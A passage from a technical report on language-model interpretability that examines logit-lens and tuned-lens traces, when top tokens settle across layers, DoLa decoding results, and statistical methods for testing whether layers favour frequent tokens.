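In newer models the top token often settles late. Hu traced six open models with the logit lens while they continued nine prompts. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and only Llama was below half. Entropy first rose with depth, then fell around the middle of the network, so the distribution had typically narrowed to a few candidates before the top token settled. Llama was the only one of the six without further training after pretraining, but its early settling may partly reflect its repetitive output.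 One run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones, and a phrase that a model is already repeating is easy to predict.

Some kinds of word seem to settle earlier than others. In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, using 2,500 short texts. Conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average, prepositions at about 25, nouns and verbs at about 27 and proper nouns at 27.9. The order was similar in news, scientific, creative and social-media text. Rathi left out everything that settled below layer 10, where the logit lens is unreliable.

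But Rathi's definition of settling differs from the one above and probably exaggerates the gap. It tracks the word that actually comes next in the text, even if the model never predicts it, and requires the word's rank to stay exactly the same for five consecutive layers. Words that fail this test count as settling at the last layer. A word in first place can easily stay there, but a word at rank 3,000 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens is unlikely to keep exactly that rank for five layers. The measure therefore depends heavily on whether the model predicts the word at all. The actual next word never reached first place at any layer in 81% of cases for verbs, compared with 33% for determiners such as "the". Much of the difference between parts of speech may come from some words being harder to guess.

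### Stages of processing

Traces can also help test whether layers at different depths do different kinds of work. Csordás and colleagues looked mainly at Llama 3.1 70B, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For most of the first half of the network, the logit lens's distribution was far from the model's output distribution. From around the middle, the KL divergence between the two fell and the overlap in their top five tokens rose sharply.

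On its own, this could just mean that the states become easier for the unembedding to decode. Csordás and colleagues have other evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. Around the same depth, the size of each update relative to the state drops considerably, especially for attention, and grows again only in the last few layers. The updates also point partly against the existing state through much of the first half of the layers, removing some of it, and tend to strengthen it in the second half.

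Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers one at a time, passing each layer's input directly to the next. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier one. In another version, they skipped the layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half then made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the top. This suggests that most layers in the second half adjust the current prediction and contribute little that later predictions need. Ten maths problems are a narrow basis for this claim, although Csordás and colleagues report their main results for other Llama and Qwen models too.

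*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, by Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), divides the network into three stages. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and studied the lenses' matrices instead of the decoded tokens:

1. For each layer, take the trained matrix minus the identity, which is the correction that the lens applies to the state.
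2. Find the directions in the state along which this correction is strongest. Lombardo and colleagues kept the top 5, 10 or 15% of all directions.
3. Measure how closely the directions for one layer line up with those for the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Plot this similarity against depth and find where the curve bends.

In all eight models the similarity rises, stays roughly level and then falls. The three stages take up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth on average. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle stage, while the first and last stages span nearly the same number of layers.

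The method looks for exactly one bend in each half of the curve, so it would return three stages for almost any curve of this shape. The tokens that the two kinds of lens decode are more informative. In the first stage, the logit lens's top token matches the model's final one in only about 1% of cases, while the trained lens's top token matches it in roughly 20 to 35%. In the middle stage, the trained lens reaches about 56% and the logit lens only 3 to 10%. The logit lens catches up in the last stage, at 30 to 50%.

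Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers place a set of candidates in the state, the middle layers favour one of them, and the last layers write it in a form that the unembedding can decode. Their account of the last layers fits the numbers well, but their account of the first layers is more doubtful, because a trained lens can predict the final token from the embedding alone, as when "States" follows "United". The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for what each stage does is only correlational.

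The gap between the lenses also affects any claim about when a token settles. If the logit lens cannot decode the middle layers of Qwen2.5, the final token will appear to settle late, even when a trained lens would show it ranked first much earlier. Hu's six models include several relatives of Qwen2.5, so some of their late settling may be an artefact of the lens.

An apparently conflicting result comes from He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, who report that every layer improves the prediction by nearly the same factor. They found this in a wide range of models, including GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B and several designs that aren't Transformers. For each layer they fitted a linear regression from the state to the next token and calculated the share of the variance that it failed to explain, PR_l. With layers numbered from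 1, the results closely follow

PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR_1

where ρ is a constant slightly below 1 for each model. The correlation between the logarithm of PR_l and the layer number was between −0.983 and −0.997.

The regression, however, predicts the token's number in the vocabulary. If "cat" were token 5,000 and "therefore" token 5,001, confusing the two would count as a tiny error. The regression probably picks up, in part, how common the next token is, because many vocabularies give low numbers to frequent pieces of text. The improvement can also be very small. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% over all 12 layers. He and Su infer that a model is halfway to its full predictive ability at its middle layer. That holds for their measure on a logarithmic scale, but it is weak evidence about the probability of any particular token. It doesn't really contradict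 Csordás and colleagues, who instead measured how the decoded distribution approaches the output.

### How far the patterns carry over

Two models can make nearly the same final predictions even when those predictions develop very differently across their layers. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) used 3,085 sentences with the last word missing, for which people had supplied completions such as "hive" or "swarm". It used the logit lens to follow the probability of these completions through small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia. The two models' final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92. But in GPT-2 the probability of the likely completions changed sharply between the second-to-last state and the last, whereas in Pythia-160M it rose gradually from layer to layer.

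GPT-2's last layer may do much more than Pythia's, or it may mainly move the state into the coordinates that the unembedding uses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute Pythia's gradual pattern to the geometry of its embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Pythia has two separate ones. In either case, a layer at 90% of the depth can look very different in the two models even if they end up favouring the same tokens.

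The decoding method introduced in *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was a practical test of how general such patterns are. It assumes that earlier layers favour words that sound plausible and later layers add the facts. *DoLa* illustrates this with the capital of Washington State, for which "Seattle" is likely at all depths but the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the higher layers. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate, its predictions of words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers, but its predictions of the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing near the top. Gupta and colleagues also found that function words appear early.

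DoLa tries to subtract the early preference. To choose an early layer for each token, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

The method picks the layer whose probabilities diverge most from the output's, then divides the output's probabilities by that layer's. Before dividing, it drops every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, because division could otherwise promote absurd tokens. In the invented trace, it would pick layer 0. "Paris" would score 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 and "the" would score 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, so after rescaling, "Paris" would rise from 80% to about 99%.

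On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Chuang and colleagues reported that LLaMA-7B's score rose from 0.41 to 0.64 on a measure of how much weight the model gives to true answers over false ones. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that part of this gain came from using the ratios as scores without rescaling them to probabilities. With rescaling, LLaMA-7B reached 0.52. They then tested nine other models. Only Pythia-6.9B gained substantially on this measure, from 0.37 to 0.52, and its accuracy on a second factual test fell from 51% to 48%. Llama 2 7B went from 0.43 to 0.44, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B didn't change, and Qwen 2 7B dropped from 0.58 to 0.51. These results use the best settings they could find for each model.

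One possible reason is that DoLa had no early preference for the wrong answer to subtract. In their traces on TruthfulQA, the correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities in the early layers, and both probabilities began to rise at the same layer. These traces also rely on the logit lens, which may fail to decode something the early layers hold. But DoLa uses the same lens, and the contrast it relies on was of little use in most of the models tested.

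Even a pattern that held in every model would describe when predictions form, not whether a layer prefers certain tokens. One context can't establish such a preference, so the early lead of "the" in the invented trace doesn't show that layers 0 and 1 favour it. More traces wouldn't settle the matter if we chose them by the word that comes next, as a comparison of parts of speech does. Such a comparison can show that "and" usually reaches the top by layer 22 when "and" is the next word. But it leaves out the cases that would reveal a preference, where layer 22 puts "and" on top and the text continues with something else.

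## Testing for a token preference across many contexts

An average over every context keeps those cases in, and they tend to push the layer's average probability for "and" above the model's.

### The average-distribution test

The test needs a large sample of text that played no part in training the lens, and preferably none in training the model either.

1. Run the model on the sample. At each position c, decode the state after layer l into a distribution q_c, and record the model's output p_c.
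2. Average over all positions to get q̄_l(v), the layer's average probability for token v, and p̄(v), the model's.
3. Calculate D(p̄‖q̄_l), a single number for the whole layer.
4. Calculate log₂[q̄_l(v) / p̄(v)] for each token. At +1, the layer gives the token twice as much probability on average as the output does, and at −1 half as much.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, the output averages 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the layer averages 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

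D(p̄‖q̄_l) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) = −0.34 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.34 bits

The log-ratios are +0.68 for A, −1.58 for B and −1 for C, so the layer favours A, by a factor of 1.6. A's term in the divergence is negative, and the positive terms come from B and C, which get too little probability. The divergence shows that the two averages differ, but we need the log-ratios to see which token the layer favours.

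The divergence also weights each token by its share of the model's output, so a token that the model almost never outputs affects the divergence only by taking probability from other tokens. If a layer gave half its average probability to "Garland" and divided the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as the output, the divergence would be about 1 bit. If "Garland" got 15/16, the divergence would be about 4 bits.

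Averaging over all positions lets two kinds of error cancel. A layer with less information than the output has less evidence to rule out "and", so it will usually give "and" a higher probability than the output does at positions where the output gives it almost none. At positions where "and" is clearly right, the same layer will give it too low a probability. Looking only at the first kind of position would make almost any layer look biased towards "and".

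### How biased is the logit lens?

Belrose and colleagues used this divergence to measure the logit lens's bias, which was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The bias lasted until the end of the network, even though they kept the model's last layer in both the logit lens and the tuned lens. For comparison, they measured a divergence of 0.0068 bits between the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

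A layer with a bias of 4 bits gives tokens, on average, one sixteenth of the probability that the model's output gives them. With a bias of 5 bits, the fraction is one thirty-second. These are geometric averages weighted by the output's probabilities. The gap between the two Pythia models corresponds to a difference of about half a percent in this fraction.

The contrast is striking, but the Pythia figure is an easier standard for finished models to meet than for layers. Both Pythia models learned from the same data, and training pushes a model's average output towards the token frequencies in that data. Their averages can therefore agree closely even though the smaller model predicts much worse in individual contexts. Training does not push the average that a logit lens decodes from layer 10 towards those frequencies.

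A score of 4 to 5 bits also doesn't require the layer to favour any particular token. A lens that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would score

log₂|V| − H(p̄)

where |V| is the number of tokens. For GPT-Neo's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the first term is 15.6 bits. If the model's average output had an entropy of about 11 bits, which is plausible for varied text, an even spread would score 4.6 bits. So the logit lens could be giving most of its probability to a few odd tokens, or it could just be giving common tokens too little.

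The log-ratios would distinguish the two cases. Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison for Pythia-6.9B by plotting the average probability of every token at four layers. In the early layers, the logit lens gave frequent tokens far less probability than the model's output did, while the tuned lens gave averages close to the output's. If GPT-Neo is similar, much of its 4 to 5 bits comes from the logit lens giving frequent tokens too little probability.

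### Predictable changes of belief

Belrose and colleagues consider the bias a reason not to interpret a logit-lens trace as a belief that changes as evidence comes in. A rational forecaster's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% today, and expects to put it at 60% on average tomorrow, should already say 60%. Applied to layers, the rule is

q_l(v) = expected value of q_(l+1)(v), given what is known at layer l

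A forecaster who breaks this rule will accept bets that lose money on average. We can treat the layer's probabilities for A, B and C as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the given token comes next. A ticket on B costs 10 cents on average. If the model's average output matches how often B occurs, the ticket pays 30 cents on average. Someone who buys one at every position, without reading the text, gains an average of 20 cents per ticket, and the total gain grows without limit.

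The argument shows that logit-lens distributions are not calibrated forecasts, meaning that their probabilities don't match how often tokens occur. This doesn't settle whether the layer has a preference. Training rewards only the final output, so layer 10 doesn't have to hold a forecast that the unembedding can decode. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens removes most of the bias from the same states with one fixed map per layer. A bettor could therefore be exploiting the logit lens's poor decoding of the state rather than a flaw in the forecast it holds.

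A real preference would also produce a predictable change if a later layer cancelled it, as layer 3 does for "the" in the invented model. Anyone who had seen a few traces could predict the fall.

A low bias also does not show that a lens decodes rational beliefs, because the rule applies in every context and the test only compares averages. A lens would have no bias if it returned the model's average output at every position, or if it decoded every context perfectly but assigned the results to the wrong contexts at random.

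### Why the measures disagree

A layer's average probabilities, the share of contexts in which a token comes first, and the average entropy can point in different directions. Take a vocabulary of seven tokens, A to G:

- In 40% of contexts, the model's output gives A 0.94 and the other six tokens 0.01 each. In the rest, it gives one of the six 0.91, A 0.04 and the remaining five 0.01 each.
- Layer R gives A 0.40 and the others 0.10 each in every context.
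- Layer S gives A 0.45 in every context, one of the others 0.50 and the remaining five 0.01 each.

Tokens B to G take turns in the leading role equally often.

| | Average probability of A | Log-ratio for A | Share of contexts with A on top | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.40 | – | 40% | 0.58 |
| Layer R | 0.40 | 0 | 100% | 2.52 |
| Layer S | 0.45 | +0.17 | 0% | 1.35 |

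Layer R's average distribution is identical to the output's, so the test finds no preference, even though A is the layer's most likely token in every context. Layer S gives A more probability than the output does, but A is never its most likely token. Entropy can't identify a favourite token, because swapping the probabilities of A and B in every context would leave it unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues found Layer R's pattern in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, where the tuned lens's top-1 tokens were mostly very frequent ones, even though its average probabilities were close to the output's. This report defines a token preference by average probability. When a token's top-1 share is high but its average probability is not, and the entropy is high, the more likely explanation is a vague prediction, in which a common token ranks first because no other token is more probable.

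### Sampling error

The sample for these averages can be much smaller than it looks. Neighbouring positions in a document share a topic and a style, so the errors at those positions are correlated. If every document contributes m positions, and any two positions in a document have a correlation of ρ, then n positions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose we have a million positions from 1,000 documents, with a modest correlation of 0.05. They are worth about 20,000 independent positions, and the true standard error is seven times what a simple calculation gives.

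The usual remedy is to resample whole documents, a form of the bootstrap:

1. From the 1,000 documents, draw 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate q̄_l, p̄ and the log-ratios from this draw. Both averages must come from the same documents, because much of the variation in subject matter then cancels.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or so.
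4. For each token, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Belrose and colleagues' test sample of 16.4 million tokens consists of about 8,000 chunks of 2,048 tokens. This is more than enough to estimate a divergence of several bits, but might not be enough to estimate the log-ratio of an uncommon token.

Another useful measure is the number of documents in which the layer gives a token more probability than the output does. A layer that strongly favours an opening bracket only in computer code could still give the bracket twice the output's average probability across all documents. A layer has a standing preference for a token only if it favours that token in most kinds of document.

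A rare token's average probability can depend heavily on a single document. Suppose the output gives a token a probability of 0.5 at one position in a million and one in a billion everywhere else. Removing the document that contains this position lowers the token's average by a factor of about 500, which shifts its log-ratio by about 9 bits. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, had a related problem when estimating token frequencies from a corpus, and dropped the rarest 30% of each vocabulary. For layers, it is better to keep every token whose average probability is above some minimum in either the layer or the output, because a cutoff based on the output alone would remove any token that a layer favours but the output never uses.

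### Tens of thousands of tests

Testing each token in a 50,257-token vocabulary separately at the 5% level would produce about 2,500 false positives per layer, even if the layer favoured none of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known example of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some directions in the model's hidden states correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive.

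The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For one layer that gives 0.05 / 50,257, or about one in a million. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k / 50,257, where k is its place in the list, and accepts every token up to that point. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted tokens at or below 5%, although strong dependence between the tests can weaken the guarantee.

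Even after correction, a very large sample makes trivial differences statistically significant. With millions of positions, a log-ratio of 0.01 could pass even the strictest threshold. It is more useful to test whether the layer gives a token at least, say, twice the probability that the output gives it. The largest of 50,000 estimated ratios will also be too high on average, because it probably ranked first partly by chance. Choosing the tokens on one half of the documents and measuring their ratios on the other half removes this bias.

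### A second corpus, seed and lens

Which tokens a model predicts most depends heavily on the text. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied the final outputs of five models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, on 50,000 short contexts from each of three corpora. They counted how often each token was among the ten most probable. In every model and corpus, at least one token made the top ten in more than 10,000 contexts. For Pythia on text from the Pile, the counts of the most common tokens correlated at 0.71 with token frequencies in the same text, but at only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of novels. Formatting must explain some of the gap, because the novels were all in lower case and contained no "The".

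A layer that seems to favour some tokens on encyclopedia articles might not favour them on novels. Comparing the layer's predictions with the model's output on the same text removes part of this problem, and works better than comparing them with word counts. Nielsen and colleagues found that Llama often predicted a full stop joined to a line break, a token that never occurred in their version of the Pile because someone had separated the two characters. If they had compared layers with word counts, every layer that predicted this token correctly would have appeared to favour it enormously.

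Testing on a second corpus is harder with a tuned lens, because its constant b_l reflects the average output on the text used to train the lens. If that text contained a lot of code, the lens may show brackets and semicolons in the early layers even when it is applied to novels, and those layers would appear to favour these tokens. Researchers would have to retrain the lens on the second corpus, or at least check whether retraining changes the result.

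Repeating the test on a model trained with a second seed checks whether a preference is an accident of one training run. It could be, since Li, Tong and colleagues found that untrained models with different random weights favour different tokens. Published work has compared seeds in untrained models, but comparing each layer's average distribution across seeds in trained models is a proposal.

The most common check is to repeat the test with a second lens. Belrose et al. and Gupta et al. both compared the logit lens with the tuned lens. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives a good reason for doing so, which is that the logit lens misses early predictions, while the tuned lens may find predictions that the model doesn't make. Agreement between the two is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone. But both lenses use the model's final normalisation and unembedding, so both can make the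 same error.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether frequent words dominated because of how the lens was trained. They retrained a tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B and cut the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000, but "the" was still the second most common top-1 token in the early layers. This is evidence against one possible cause, the extra weight that the loss gives to frequent tokens, though only for this one word.

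### Shuffled contexts

If a layer favours a token whatever the text, it should also do so when the text makes no sense. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of scrambled text on the model's final state, though not on earlier layers. They first looked for the direction in the state that best represents how common tokens are. Using least squares, they fitted a vector d so that

W_U · d ≈ log(token frequency) + constant

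and then measured how far the final state extends along d, as a multiple of d's own length. Call this multiple λ. At λ = 1, this part of the state alone would reproduce roughly the token frequencies of the training text.

On 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high in all the Llama models tested and fell as the models read more of each passage. In Llama-3.2-1B, λ stayed high throughout when the tokens of each passage were shuffled. In Llama-3.2-3B, when two unrelated articles were joined after 100 or 200 tokens, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. The decline therefore depends on how informative the text is, not just on how much of it the model has read.

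For the average-distribution test, p̄ must therefore come from the same shuffled text as q̄_l. The model's output moves towards common tokens when the text is shuffled, so comparing q̄_l with its output on normal text would make every layer look biased. Early positions in a passage have a similar effect, and they make up a larger share of short passages.

If a token's log-ratio stays about the same after shuffling, the preference does not depend on grammar or meaning. It could still depend on the topic, because a shuffled medical article still contains the same medical words. Drawing each token at random from the whole corpus would rule this out. Either version could be run at every layer, though this is only a proposal.

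λ is not a complete measure of preference, however. In Llama-3.1-70B it becomes negative after enough context, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses frequent tokens. But the rest of the state can also raise the logits of frequent tokens. It is perpendicular to d, but the logits it produces can still correlate with frequency, because the unembedding doesn't preserve right angles.

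### Random states

Some tokens might come out on top because of the unembedding, whatever the layer does. To check this, we can replace each state with a random vector of the same length and decode it. In d dimensions, a random vector of length r gives token v a logit with a standard deviation of

r × ‖w_v‖ / √d

where ‖w_v‖ is the length of the token's vector in the unembedding. Tokens with long vectors get more extreme logits, both high and low, so they come first more often. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors. It estimates how probable a token is from the fixed bonus or penalty in the final LayerNorm, not from text, so the result is only suggestive. But it does suggest that random states would often decode to rare tokens. If a layer's real states decode to the same ones,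 we don't need a preference to explain them.

The lengths must match because a vector's length can affect which tokens it decodes to. *Backward Lens* (2024) found that vectors with a length close to zero decode to much the same tokens as the zero vector. Normalisation usually removes differences in length, but it includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, and for a tiny vector that constant dominates. In a tuned lens, length matters more generally, because a short state has little influence compared with b_l.

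Real states often have a large component in common, which will raise some tokens in every context. Independent random vectors lack this shared component, so a better control is to apply the same random rotation to all the real states and then decode them. This preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but changes which tokens the shared component raises. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such rotations, along with untrained and partly trained networks, as controls for interpretability research in general, but applying them to token preferences is a proposal.

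To test whether layer 3 favours the ten most frequent tokens, we would compare their combined share of q̄_l with their share under each rotation. With B rotations, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), so 20 rotations are enough to reach the 5% level. Testing all 50,257 tokens separately with Bonferroni's correction would take about a million rotations, so choosing one group of tokens in advance takes much less computation.

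### The mean state

The last control averages the hidden states and decodes the mean. The result usually differs from q̄_l, the average of the decoded distributions, because softmax is nonlinear. The decoded mean shows which tokens the constant part of the states favours. Subtracting the mean state from each state before decoding shows how much of the preference remains. If the preference disappears, it came from this constant part and not from a response to the text.

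*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026) decoded the mean state of a 130-million-parameter model. The model isn't a Transformer, and its single layer updates one state vector as each token arrives. The mean state had a length of about 107, compared with about 132 for a typical state, and decoded to a comma, "and", "the", "in", "to" and "a". Its scores across the vocabulary had a rank correlation of 0.46 with token frequency. The average of the model's token embeddings shared none of its top ten tokens with the mean state, so the result was not simply an average of the input words.

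Wang tested whether a model would store such a constant in the final output step instead, if it could, by adding a trainable bonus for each token to a smaller version of the model. The bonus came to favour the same function words, but the mean state shrank by only 6%. Wang suggests that the mean state may also serve another purpose, such as keeping the state's length stable for normalisation.

A similar constant is plausible in Transformers. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a common direction in the output embeddings encodes average output probabilities, and Liu and colleagues found a direction for token frequency in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. A constant push along such a direction would favour many frequent tokens at once. But Wang trained each model only once and didn't measure how removing the mean state changes the predictions.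 In a Transformer, a preference in the mean state after layer 10 could also have come from the embedding or any earlier layer.

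## Frequent words in the early layers

If Transformers do have a constant push towards frequent tokens, it should be easiest to see in the early layers, before much context has entered the state. Gupta and colleagues found what looks like such a push in four open models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The first layers' top-1 tokens are mostly very common words and punctuation marks, and most of them are no longer ranked first at the output. Gupta and colleagues describe these tokens as statistical guesses that later layers refine. But a lens will also put common words on top when it can decode little else from the state, which could also explain the finding.

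### What the tuned lens shows

Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. The next 90 account for 16 to 20%, the next 900 for 16 to 21%, and the remaining tens of thousands for 35 to 40%.

The models had to continue Wikipedia prefixes that are typically a sentence or two long, though the shortest are only a few words, such as "Volume production". Every prefix ends with a complete word, so the next token is usually a new word or a punctuation mark rather than the rest of a split word. This probably raises the share of common words somewhat in both the early and final predictions.

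At each layer, they decoded the state with the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had published and noted which frequency group the top-1 token belonged to. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-1 tokens at the first layer and 33% at the output. In Llama3-8B the figures were about 57% and 30%, and the other two models showed a similar trend. Rare tokens made up about 10% at the first layer and roughly four times as much at the output.

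They also measured how often a layer's top-1 token differed from the final one. When the first layer of Pythia-6.9B or Llama3-8B ranked one of the ten most frequent tokens highest, the output had a different top token in almost 80% of cases. When the first layer's top token was outside the 100 most frequent, the figure was close to 100%. The top token changed less often after deeper layers.

The 80% includes cases where one common word replaced another, such as "of" for "the", so it overstates the share of common words that gave way to rarer ones. If 75% of the first layer's choices are among the ten most frequent tokens and a fifth of those match the output, then for roughly 15% of all prefixes the first layer's top choice is a common token that is also the model's final choice.

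### "The" at its base rate

Suppose that "the" is the most common next token and that its base rate, meaning its share of all next tokens, is 5%. A predictor without access to the context, such as a lens that ignores its input, does best by giving every token its base rate every time. A predictor that uses the context well gives "the" a probability of 81% in 5 contexts out of 100 and 1% in the other 95, where another token is more likely.

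| | Without context | Well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "the" in the 5 contexts that favour it | 5% | 81% |
| Probability of "the" in the other 95 contexts | 5% | 1% |
| Average probability of "the" | 5% | 5% |
| Contexts with "the" on top | 100 | 5 |

(For the well-informed predictor, the average is (5 × 81% + 95 × 1%) / 100 = 5%.)

The predictor without context ranks "the" first 20 times as often, but gives it the same average probability. If this predictor were an early layer and the other were the model's output, the layer would look like an extreme case of what Gupta and colleagues found. All its top-1 tokens would be among the ten most frequent, and the output would replace 95% of them. The layer still wouldn't have a token preference in the sense used here, because its log-ratio for "the" would be zero.

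The early layers of Pythia-6.9B resemble a predictor that ignores context, since the tuned lens's average probabilities there are close to the output's. However, the first layer's decoded predictions must depend on the text to some extent. Without context, the same token would rank first for every prefix, but at this layer the top token varies among several common ones, and nearly a quarter of the top-1 tokens are not among the ten most frequent.

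### Does the first layer use the current word?

The obvious source of variation is the current token. A bigram prediction uses only that token, for example predicting "the" after "of" or "States" after "United".

*Bigram Subnetworks* gives some reason to expect early layers to favour frequent words. In Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters and GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 large, the paper searched for a small set of weights that produces bigram predictions when all other weights, except those of the embeddings and normalisation, are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, a set containing 0.17% of the non-embedding weights produced log-probabilities that correlated at 0.959 with those of real bigram statistics. The first layer's MLP contained more of these weights than any other part of the model.

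The paper also used linear regression to measure how far each layer's states are from the input embeddings and from the final states. In the full models, the first layer sharply shifts the state from representing the current token towards representing the next one.

A predictor of this kind would also often rank a common token first, because the most likely next token after many words is a comma, "of" or "the". We propose a simple way to measure how often this would happen. For each prefix, we would look up the token that most often follows its last token, then calculate what share of these tokens are among the ten most frequent. If the share for Pythia's vocabulary were close to 75%, the current token would be enough to explain which tokens the first layer favours.

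The overturned choices suggest that the first layer's predictions are worse than that. If its rare tokens were mostly good completions like "States" after "United", a fair number would also be the model's final choice, but almost none are. The total of about 15% isn't impressive either. If "the" were the output's top token for 10% of prefixes, for example, a predictor that always chose "the" would match the output 10% of the time.

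So the tuned lens seems to decode some influence of the text from the first layer, but not much useful context. This doesn't contradict *Bigram Subnetworks*, which studied smaller models without the tuned lens. The weights could also prepare a bigram prediction that an affine map cannot yet decode well.

### The logit lens shows the opposite

Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens dominate the same early layers when the logit lens is used, while the most frequent tokens are a minority. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states and to the large size of the group of rare tokens.

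Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, and about 49,000 of them are outside the 1,000 most frequent. If a lens's top-1 tokens were chosen at random, 98% of them would come from this larger group. We would therefore expect a large share of rare tokens even if the decoding were meaningless, so a large share doesn't show that the early layers favour rare words in general.

These counts don't rule out a preference for particular rare words. They would be the same whether a thousand different rare tokens each came top once or one rare token came top a thousand times, but only the second would suggest a standing preference. To distinguish the two cases, we would have to count individual tokens.

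The average probabilities are more informative about common words. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, neither lens assigns these words a noticeably higher average probability than the output does, despite the top-1 result.

### Could the lens be responsible?

Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether the tuned lens itself introduces the common words. First, they compared the tuned lens's average probabilities with the output's. The two nearly match, which led them to conclude that the lens does not place additional probability on frequent tokens.

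That conclusion seems right, but the check can't show where the frequent words come from, because the predictor without context in the table above would pass it perfectly.

The second check used a lens retrained with "the" at a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss, about the same weight as a token from the group ranked 101 to 1,000. "The" was the second most common top-1 token in the early layers both before and after the change.

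How much this shows depends on what exactly they reduced. Suppose it was the term for "the" in every KL divergence. If w(v) is the weight on token v, then the best prediction for a lens without any context is

q(v) ∝ w(v) · p̄(v)

where p̄ is the model's average output. With a weight of 0.001, the probability of "the" would fall from 5% to about 0.005%, and the word should have all but disappeared from the top. Since it didn't, they probably reduced the weight of whole positions instead, such as those where "the" comes next.

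That version would be a better test. In the example, removing the five contexts that favour "the" lowers its average probability in the remaining ones from 5% to 1%. A lens that only reproduced averages would then rank some other common token first. In real text the drop would be smaller, because the model often gives "the" a moderate probability without ranking it first. Still, if they did reduce the weight of those positions, the result is some evidence that the early states themselves favour "the" at certain positions, such as after "of".

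Even a lens with no bias toward particular tokens would predict common words if the hidden state contained little information about the context.

### Why only in the early layers?

Gupta and colleagues also make a more general argument. Each layer's lens was trained separately with the same loss function. If the loss were responsible for the common words, they should dominate at every layer, but they dominate only in the early ones.

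This works against any artefact that is the same whatever the state contains. It doesn't work against one that depends on how much the lens can decode. As a simple model of the second kind, suppose a layer's decoded distribution is a blend of the output and its average:

q_c = w · p_c + (1 − w) · p̄

where w rises from 0 to 1 with depth. The average of q_c over all contexts is p̄ at every depth, so no layer ever gives "the" extra probability. In one context, let the output give "Paris" 60% and "the" 1%, and let their base rates be close to 0% and 5%. "The" is on top as long as

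0.05 (1 − w) + 0.01 w > 0.60 w

which means that w is below about 0.08. From then on "Paris" leads. Common words therefore dominate only the early layers in this model too, although the lens and its training are the same throughout. Real lenses don't blend distributions in exactly this way, but the argument needs only a lens that falls back on the average when it can decode little else.

We could measure how far the lens falls back by training a second tuned lens on shuffled states:

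1. Save the states after layer l and the model's output for a large number of positions.
2. Pair each output with the state from a randomly chosen other position.
3. Train a tuned lens on these mismatched pairs.
4. Compare its top-1 tokens and its loss with those of the normal lens, using the same new text for both.

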